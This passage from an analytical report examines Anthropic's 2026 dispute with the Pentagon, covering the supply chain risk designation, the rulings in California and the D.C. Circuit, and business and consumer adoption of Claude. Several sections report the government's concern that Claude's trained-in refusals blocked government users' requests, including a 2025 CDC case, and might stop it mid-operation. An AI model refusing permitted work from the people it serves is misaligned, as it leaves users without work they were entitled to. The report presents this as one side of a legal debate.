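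Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks. On May 1, the Pentagon made such deals with seven vendors and left Anthropic out, according to the RoboRhythms blog post *The Pentagon Just Picked Seven AI Vendors and Anthropic Wasn't One*.

In mid-June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider. Hegseth boasted that it had thrown the company out "forever" (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). The department did not explain what it counted as a workflow, so the figure is hard to check. If the figure is accurate, the military replaced most of its use of a leading model in under four months, during a war, but may still have relied on Claude for up to a third of its AI workflows.

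### The Pentagon's argument

A commander needs to know before an operation that the equipment will work. Unlike a rifle, a language model is usually a service that its maker keeps updating and may be able to withdraw or train to refuse requests. The Pentagon could therefore object to Anthropic's restrictions even if it did not want to do either of the things they forbade.

The wording of the restrictions also creates uncertainty because people can disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance or a "fully" autonomous weapon. For example, a missile defense system may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. The military's lawyers might consider it a lawful defensive system, while Anthropic might consider it a forbidden weapon. If Anthropic can enforce its own reading, an unelected private company has a veto over how the country defends itself. Congress and the courts already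 limit surveillance and the use of force, and officials have to answer to them.

The department repeated this point in March, saying that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting lawful military use of a tool the military depends on. Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* also describes officials' worry about rival powers that would accept no such limits. The more deeply the military had built Claude into its systems, the more harm a refusal in the middle of an operation could do.

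The Pentagon might want to do more than cancel one contract because other companies could still build Claude into software they sold to the military. Axios called the supply chain risk designation a very blunt tool but "arguably the best one" the department had to prevent that. When the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had enough grounds to see Claude's continued integration as a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

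Amodei answered that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no role in operational decisions. Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had never affected a government mission. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't fully address the Pentagon's concern about what might happen in a future crisis.

Critics of the designation pointed out that federal law defines supply chain risk in terms of an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly negotiated over a contract. A group of former defense and intelligence officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, called the use of this power against an American company a dangerous precedent. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought it looked like "massive overreach".

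The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier and a fair reason to keep Claude out of weapons systems. It is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A military customer could raise the same objection to any developer that keeps usage restrictions, whichever party is in power, so these developers should expect some friction even under a friendly administration.

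### What Anthropic lost directly

The known loss was small. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $19 billion by March 2026, according to an investor quoted in the Financial Times. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, Anthropic would have earned $100 million a year, or roughly half a percent of that revenue. The $2 million that the Pentagon had visibly committed was about one ten-thousandth of it.

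Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The figure may leave out some government use, such as Claude inside products that Palantir or other contractors sell. Even so, the direct sales Anthropic risked by refusing the Pentagon's terms were too small to threaten its solvency.

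Some technology firms depend heavily on government business. Palantir earned about 54% of its 2025 revenue from government contracts, and SpaceX warned investors that good relations with federal agencies were critical to its business. A safety-focused developer that relied this much on government customers would be in serious trouble if it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic's experience is therefore weak evidence of how a smaller developer built around defense work would fare.

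The loss of future sales may matter more. According to Brookings, federal obligations for AI rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. A developer shut out of defense work misses a growing share of that market, while its rivals learn what the military needs and build their products into its systems. Anthropic also lost its position as an early supplier to the classified networks and its regular channel for advising the Pentagon. Nobody has estimated the value of either. These direct losses are separate from private customers' reactions to the dispute.

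### Civilian agencies carried on

Trump's directive to every federal agency did not end civilian use of Claude. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through a reseller in May and again in July, while Anthropic was fighting the government in court. The Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it. Even the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. These details come from FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The August ruling against the government cited the use of Mythos as a reason to doubt the government's stated security concerns.

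Senior officials contradicted one another in public. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". A day later, Emil Michael, who leads research and engineering at the Pentagon, posted that the company was still designated a supply chain risk. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the government's stance seemed contradictory "because it is" and that the designation had never made sense.

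Officials at the health department were using their discretion in Anthropic's favor. The department had given Claude to all its workers in December 2025. In October 2026 it planned to give Anthropic a new contract without competing bids, ahead of a broader competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the aim was to keep Claude running when an earlier discount expired.

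That discount dated from August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for $1. On October 27, 2026, GSA replaced it with a pay-per-use agreement that gives agencies 40% off and requires no minimum purchase. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) notes that OpenAI had moved to the same kind of pricing a month earlier, so Anthropic's terms were roughly the same as its main competitor's.

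Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations were using Claude by then, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. It also gave examples of why agencies might want to keep using Claude. In one, a federal security team used Mythos to find and fix a flaw in about two days. The flaw could have let an attacker take over a critical system, and a human security test had missed it the month before.

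These are the company's own figures, and much of the growth came while Claude was almost free. They show that civilian agencies were willing to use a supplier the president had told them to drop, but it is not yet clear how much those agencies will pay, because the new prices had been in force for only a few weeks by early December. The company's military business had not recovered. The designation still stood, and rivals held the classified work.

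### Party and procurement before AI

Research on older contracts suggests that party connections affect who wins federal work. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, studied large listed US companies whose directors had held political posts. They compared the companies' contracts before and after Republicans took both houses of Congress in the 1994 midterm elections. Companies with Republican-connected boards won significantly more contract money afterwards, and those with Democratic-connected boards won less. The researchers describe the effect as large, and it remained after they controlled for industry and other company characteristics.

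*Partisan Procurement* (Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, 2021) looks at the agencies instead, using federal contracts from 2003 to 2015. After the White House changed party, a larger share of the firms holding contracts were new, but only in agencies where political appointees had more influence. The White House changed party only once in that period, in 2009, when the financial crisis was also changing what the government bought. Both studies report averages across many suppliers, so neither gives the odds that a particular AI developer will lose a contract.

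Anthropic's case only partly fits these findings. The same administration made both the award and the designation, with no election in between. Political appointees drove the break at the Pentagon, as one might expect from the second study, but Lutnick, also an appointee, was friendly. The dispute over military use seems to have mattered at least as much as party.

The market for advanced AI also differs from most of what these researchers studied. An agency can easily switch between the many suppliers of office furniture, but only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, and an agency's work may suffer if it drops one. That gave civilian officials a practical reason to keep buying from Anthropic, though a weaker one if its models fell behind.

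## What the courts did about the Pentagon's designation

Anthropic challenged the supply chain risk designation in two courts on March 9, 2026, winning in one and losing in the other. The rulings freed the company from most of what Trump and Hegseth had ordered against it, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

### Why there were two cases

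Hegseth's formal determination of March 3 rested on two statutes, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The final rulings, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), set out the statutes, whose definitions differ in a few important words.

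| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress's 2010 concern about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
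| Main safeguard | A written finding that milder measures won't work, explained to Congress | The same written finding, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which officials may delay if the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Because § 4713 bars every other court from reviewing an exclusion, Anthropic had to challenge that half of the designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It took the other half to a district court in San Francisco, where it could also challenge Trump's directive to all agencies and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors must cut every tie with the company.

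Anthropic had to win both cases to get rid of the label. Each court could lift only the designation challenged before it, and either designation was enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out.

### The first rulings, in March and April

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She made clear that the Pentagon didn't have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

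The injunction mattered most outside the Pentagon. Treasury, the State Department, GSA and several other agencies had cut off Claude within about a week of Trump's post. One State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The injunction probably contributed a good deal to the growth in civilian use by the autumn, since without it, using Claude would have meant defying a presidential instruction.

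Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did accept that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

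### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin issued her final ruling in the Northern District of California on August 27. She wrote that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Michael dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation.

A company that alleges retaliation under the First Amendment must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response was harsh enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Even then, the government can win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

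The government did not contest the second point. On the first, it argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been explaining in public why it thought certain uses of AI were dangerous. She based her finding on motive largely on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as one of the reasons the risk had grown.

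The government's best answer was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and the Pentagon acted only after the refusal. Lin replied that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. She also noted that on March 4, the day after the Pentagon formally determined that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

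The timing is less clear-cut than Lin suggested. She stressed that the punishment came the day after Dario Amodei's public refusal on February 26. But Hegseth had already threatened the designation at a meeting on February 24 if Anthropic didn't accept the terms by February 27, which fits the government's account. In Lin's favor, the dispute had been in the news since January, and she found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain concern before then. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which makes it hard to believe that he feared sabotage by the company.

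Like the designation's critics, Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden code, and she ruled that Anthropic did not fit its definition. Michael had at first warned that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot reach it, change it or see what users type. The government then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that many defense technology suppliers could do that, and that the military tests each new model before using it.

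The Pentagon had also skipped steps. It produced no discussion of milder measures. Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. The government argued that a reorganization had given his office the job and that any error was harmless. Lin rejected both arguments. She also held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice before the government acted.

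The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to military contractors. This was the most important point for Anthropic's survival, because the order had threatened its supply of chips. Even so, the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against the order.

Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's order set aside. She turned down the government's request for a seven-day delay. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost one statutory claim against five agencies that had taken only interim steps.

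### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" and "deny"

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would perform when needed, because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

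Lin had considered one such refusal and given it little weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She also found that the limits on weapons and surveillance were only written terms, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. The courts' accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because a developer that cannot change a model after delivery has still influenced, during training, what the model will refuse.

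The deciding question was then whether a supplier must intend harm to be a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that it must, because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority disagreed. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a company that designs its product to decline a task has manipulated the design so as to deny a function, and what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

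The text gives the majority some support. "Maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, and the 2018 statute uses "any person" where the older one uses "an adversary". But the list begins with sabotage, and "otherwise manipulate" can naturally mean doing something similar by other means.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read it that way in her dissent. She argued that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and about subversion "carried out through deceptive means". In May she had told the lawyers, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness". She also objected on practical grounds that, under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

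The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. Lin had instead identified the protected speech as the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms. On due process, the majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It left the policy question to elected leaders and their appointees, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

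A future defense secretary could use this precedent against another developer with quite different politics. Leading developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's definition does not depend on which party a company seems to favor. Officials would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the September ruling suggests that judges will defer heavily to them on both findings.

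### What remained in force, and the request for rehearing

After September, only the § 4713 exclusion remained. Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation had all failed in court. The exclusion bars Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but it does not stop them from using Claude elsewhere in their business.

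On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not answered by early December.

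A recent dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests how quickly the court might act. Orrick (2025), a law firm's news service, described the petition for rehearing on October 3, 2025. The full court granted it on December 17, vacated the three-judge panel's opinion and scheduled argument for late February, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025). On a similar schedule, Anthropic would get an answer around the end of December 2026 and a hearing in early 2027.

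Even a grant might not help Anthropic immediately. In the bureau's case, a district court had already issued an injunction, and the full court kept it in place. Anthropic has no injunction against the § 4713 exclusion, so even if the full court threw out the September opinion, the exclusion would probably continue until the judges decided the case, unless they suspended it.

### What a lawsuit can protect

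A court can remove a label and stop officials from punishing a company for what it says, but it generally can't make an agency buy from that company. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling left agencies free to end their contracts lawfully. She also saw that the department could enforce Hegseth's boycott quietly, by declining to give future work to contractors that dealt with Anthropic; those contractors might never learn why they were passed over.

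Litigation is also slow compared with procurement. Anthropic got temporary relief in San Francisco after 17 days, but it waited five and a half months for Lin's final ruling and more than six for the ruling against it in Washington. The Pentagon said it had moved most of its AI work to other suppliers by mid-June, before its September 1 deadline for removing Claude. A win in September would have lifted the exclusion, but the military would have had little reason to move the work back.

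Amazon had a longer wait over JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon awarded it to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that Trump had interfered because he was hostile to its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post. In February 2020 a judge halted work on the contract. The Pentagon reviewed the bids and chose Microsoft again, then cancelled the project in July 2021, under President Joe Biden, saying that its needs had changed. In December 2022 it selected Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a replacement worth up to $9 billion.

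Amazon's lawsuit held up a rival's contract, and Amazon eventually got a share of the work. That took three years and came after a change of president, and no court ever decided whether Trump's hostility had affected the award. Amazon could wait because its cloud business was already earning tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic was disputing its own exclusion, so it had no rival's contract to hold up while the case went on.

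The closer parallel is with the law firms that Trump targeted by executive order in 2025. He objected to their ties to lawyers he regarded as enemies and to cases he opposed, and accused them of endangering national security and of illegal discrimination. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won in the district courts. The government appealed, and Bloomberg's *Ex-Trump Official, Obama Picks to Decide Big Law Orders Case* (2026) reported that a D.C. Circuit panel including Rao would hear the combined case on May 14, 2026. WilmerHale still takes cases against the administration, and its lawyers signed Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

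Judges helped these firms quickly. One blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie within a week, but the firm told the court that clients had already begun to leave. Its 15 largest clients brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue, and all of them held or were seeking government contracts. The firm gave these figures while trying to prove harm, and they show how much business was at risk rather than how much it finally lost.

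Nine other large law firms made deals with Trump instead of suing, and together promised nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes he supported. They gave up some independence to avoid a fight that the four firms that sued went on to win at trial level. But a managing partner in March 2025 could not have known how the judges would rule, or how many clients would stay with the firm during a lawsuit.

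## Whether government hostility drives away private customers

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but many of its private customers also sell to the government. If those customers drop Claude to protect their federal work, a government ban could cost Anthropic a large part of the commercial market. The company's executives swore in March 2026 that this had begun, but a record number of American businesses started paying for Claude that same month.

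### How a small ban can reach a large market

Suppose an engineering firm makes a profit of $40 million a year on Pentagon work, and Claude is worth $500,000 a year more to it than the nearest rival. Its lawyers are 95% sure that it can lawfully keep using Claude in the rest of its business. A 5% chance of losing the Pentagon work is an expected loss of $2 million a year, so the firm switches, even though it thinks the government is probably wrong about the law. A software company with no government sales doesn't face this risk, so it has no reason to leave.

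A contractor in this position cares about both what the law allows and how widely officials might apply a ban. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, but the formal designation was much narrower. The Northern District of California explained that the statute behind the designation, § 3252, covers sensitive systems used for purposes like intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, and some of the technology bought for them. It excludes equipment a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. Under this rule, an aircraft maker's staff could use Claude to design a passenger jet, though the company could not build Claude into a weapons system.

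In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said that Hegseth's version would be "a death blow" because it would cut Anthropic off from partners such as Amazon, but that the legal power behind it was quite narrow. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, expected the courts to throw out a wider boycott "quite quickly", though he could not rule out that the Pentagon would try one. A contractor could agree with both of them and still stop working with Anthropic, since it would bear the risk until a court ruled.

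The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in what its contractors used, because their software can end up in military systems. On March 5 its chief information officer told officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense suppliers. The department may also have approached companies directly. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said under oath that a major investor had told him the department was contacting companies in the investor's portfolio about their use of Claude. This account is secondhand, but if it is accurate, some companies heard from the department itself and not only through a social media post.

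### The losses Anthropic's executives swore to

In a sworn declaration quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Rao estimated how much revenue Anthropic could lose under different readings of the ban. If customers stopped using Claude in their work for the Pentagon but kept using it elsewhere, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. The loss would be much larger if they thought that any dealings with Anthropic endangered their government contracts. Rao expected defense contractors to be the most likely to take this broader view, and estimated that revenue from them and other companies dependent on the Pentagon could fall by 50% to 100%. After allowing for how likely each customer was to take that view, he estimated that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" across its whole business in 2026.

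In sworn March filings, Anthropic's executives also described smaller and more definite losses: a $15 million deal that a customer had paused, and $80 million of deals held up over cancellation rights. Together these come to about 0.7% of the company's annualized revenue at the end of February, which Bloomberg Government put at $14 billion. The customers who asked for cancellation rights still wanted to buy Claude, but they wanted to be able to leave if the dispute got worse. Such terms hurt a developer with enormous long-term computing bills, because it can't count on the revenue.

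More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". The court described only one partner that had switched. That partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, moved to a competitor's model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. The FDA is not part of the Pentagon, so Trump's order to every federal agency is the more likely cause.

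The executives had a reason to describe the danger in strong terms, since they were asking a judge for emergency relief. But the government did not dispute that defense contractors were reviewing their reliance on Claude and in many cases looking to end it. Trade associations for government contractors also told the court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen".

Rao forecast billions in losses if the full set of measures stayed in force, but Judge Lin suspended most of them on March 26, four weeks after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic's later growth therefore doesn't prove him wrong. On the day of the ruling, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported an even larger estimate, which outsiders can't check, from unnamed insiders who thought a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming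 years.

### Figma and products built on Claude

Companies can also lose government sales because of the AI models in their products. Figma, which makes design software, used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. In May 2026 it told investors that selling to the government might become harder if Anthropic remained a designated supply chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Figma could lose sales if the government barred Claude and the company could not find a suitable replacement.

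Maintaining a separate version of a product for federal agencies is expensive, so a software maker that sells to them might choose a model that all its customers are allowed to use. Anthropic could then lose more than the federal part of that company's business, and a small number of government buyers would determine which model thousands of private users got. Figma did not report doing this, and companies list many risks in their filings that never come true. Its disclosure is good evidence that it took the threat seriously, but doesn't show that Anthropic lost sales.

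### What businesses spent

The best public evidence on private customers comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Each month, Ramp uses card payments and paid invoices to calculate what share of its customers paid a given AI company. The sample includes more than 50,000 US businesses, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). One business can pay several AI companies, so the companies' shares can add up to more than the share of businesses that pay for AI.

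The figures below for late 2025 and January 2026 come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, *Business AI adoption flatlines* and *Anthropic's breakout month*. Those for February to April come from Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The last two rows come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

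| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change from the month before (points) | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | +2.1 | 35.8% |
| November 2025 | 15.1% | +0.8 | 34.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | +1.6 | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | +4.9 | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% |
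| June 2026 | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% |

Anthropic gained more ground in March, the first full month after Hegseth's announcement, than in any previous month. Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time.

The later rows may not be comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI's share had grown by only 0.3% in the year to April, but it was about seven points higher in June, after a month that Ramp described as flat. A change in how Ramp counts is more likely than a sudden rush of customers to both companies. Comparisons within the earlier rows or within the later rows are safer, and in both sets Anthropic gained on OpenAI.

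Large companies' statements to reporters fit the data. Several Fortune 500 companies said they were not changing their contracts with Anthropic, and Brian Delahunty, a vice president of engineering at Google, said he had no plans "to change anything". In Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic*, Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe explained that removing Claude is "a big deal" once a company has built its systems around it. A developer whose product was easier to replace would have had less protection against losing customers.

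### What the spending data leave out

Ramp's index gives much better evidence that most businesses stayed than of what defense contractors did. Ramp is a corporate card company, and probably few of its customers are large contractors. Suppose that 2% of the businesses in the sample were defense contractors, that 30% of these paid for Claude, and that half of those stopped in March. Their leaving would lower Anthropic's share by 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice in a month when the share rose by more than six.

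The index counts customers, so a business that cuts its spending on Claude by 90% still counts as one. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the data omit free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily each business uses what it buys. A contractor that removed Claude from a product but kept a few subscriptions for its programmers would look unchanged in the index.

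When Anthropic took the lead in April, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company's large corporate projects were "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*. Ramp counts invoices too, but the objection still has some merit if the largest buyers don't use Ramp.

Revenue is also far more concentrated than these percentages suggest. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses accounted for 80% of what Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of that 1% were venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Anthropic was strongest among such firms. In March, 66% of Ramp's venture-backed customers paid for Claude, while 59% paid OpenAI. If these companies have few Pentagon contracts, as seems likely, Anthropic's most valuable customers had little reason to fear Hegseth.

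### How consumers reacted

The clearest reaction came from people using chatbots on their phones, and much of it was against OpenAI. On Saturday, February 28, the day after OpenAI took Anthropic's place at the Pentagon, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, and its one-star reviews rose 775%. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports these estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store that day, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

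Daily percentages make the damage to OpenAI look greater than it was. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on that Saturday, but they were down only 2% from the week before. Its mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's. Customers who delete an app in anger can also easily reinstall it later.

Some of Claude's new users paid for it. Revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% on the Friday of the announcement and a further 25% on the Saturday. Card records for about 28 million US consumers, from the analysis firm Indagari, cover a longer period. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reported that paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, and that most new subscribers chose the $20-a-month plan. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) put the rise in paying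 consumers since January at about 75%, with gains continuing after a spike in March. The lower figure may mean that some early subscribers had left, or that the two reports started counting from different points.

Consumers who sympathized with Anthropic could not have replaced lost business customers for long. Ramp calls business use Anthropic's most important source of revenue. The Indagari data exclude business use, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*.

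### Whether the attack helped sales

Axios argued in March that the administration had tried to cripple Anthropic and was "just giving it a leg up". This is probably true for the consumer app, at least for a few days. Downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and it's hard to think of another event that would explain the timing. But Claude was already climbing in Apple's store, from 124th on January 28 to about 100 places higher by February 22, five days before Trump's post. The steepest rise in paying subscribers also began in late January. The dispute was already in the news by then, but so were new products and a viral advertising campaign.

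The case is weaker for businesses. Anthropic's monthly gains in Ramp's data grew steadily from 0.8 points in November to 4.9 in February, and February included at most one working day after the break with the Pentagon. Given that trend, the March increase was not very surprising. Businesses also tend to pay some time after they decide to buy, so part of the March increase probably reflects decisions made before the designation.

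Kharazian credits Anthropic's rise to its products, especially the programming tool Claude Code and the office assistant Claude Cowork. His data on SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, are consistent with that explanation. When Democrats did well in the November 2026 elections, investors lowered their valuation of the company because its owner, Elon Musk, was close to Trump. Kharazian thought they had overreacted, since the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI had just risen by 2.2 percentage points in a month, to 6.3%. That rise came before the election, so it can't show how businesses responded to the result, but Musk's politics were already well known in October. Business buyers seem to care much more about how well a model works than about its maker's political standing.

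The April figures give little support to the idea that the dispute had a large effect on business sales in either direction. Judge Lin's injunction had just removed the threat to most customers, so if fear had been holding many of them back, sales growth should have sped up. Instead, the monthly gain fell from 6.3 points to 3.8. The slowdown could reflect a burst of publicity wearing off, but it could also reflect a company running out of customers who were easy to win.

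The dispute probably brought Anthropic a wave of consumers, lost it some business among contractors, and made little difference to the much larger number of companies that wanted Claude for programming. The evidence for losses among contractors comes mostly from Anthropic itself. The company also had an unusually popular product and won an injunction within a month, so a developer with neither advantage would be a better test of how much a hostile government can damage private sales.

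### A comparison that would separate the causes

A researcher could measure the effect of fear by comparing businesses that held Pentagon contracts on February 26 with businesses that did not but were similar in industry, size, funding and previous spending on AI. Both groups had access to the same new Claude products and saw the same news, so a difference that emerged between them after February 27 would mostly reflect the threat to government work.

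Suppose that a quarter of contractors and a quarter of similar businesses paid for Claude in February, and that by April the shares were 27% and 33%. Contractors gained two points while similar businesses gained eight, so the threat left the share of contractors paying for Claude about six points lower than it would otherwise have been, even though Anthropic's sales to them rose. This estimate assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the threat, which the researcher could check by comparing the two groups in the months before the dispute.

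If fear was the cause, the gap should be widest among companies that depend most on the Pentagon, and it should narrow after the injunction of March 26. The comparison would need to cover spending as well as customer numbers, and include purchases of Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon. Anthropic's sales records, matched with public contract data, would suit this better than Ramp's data.

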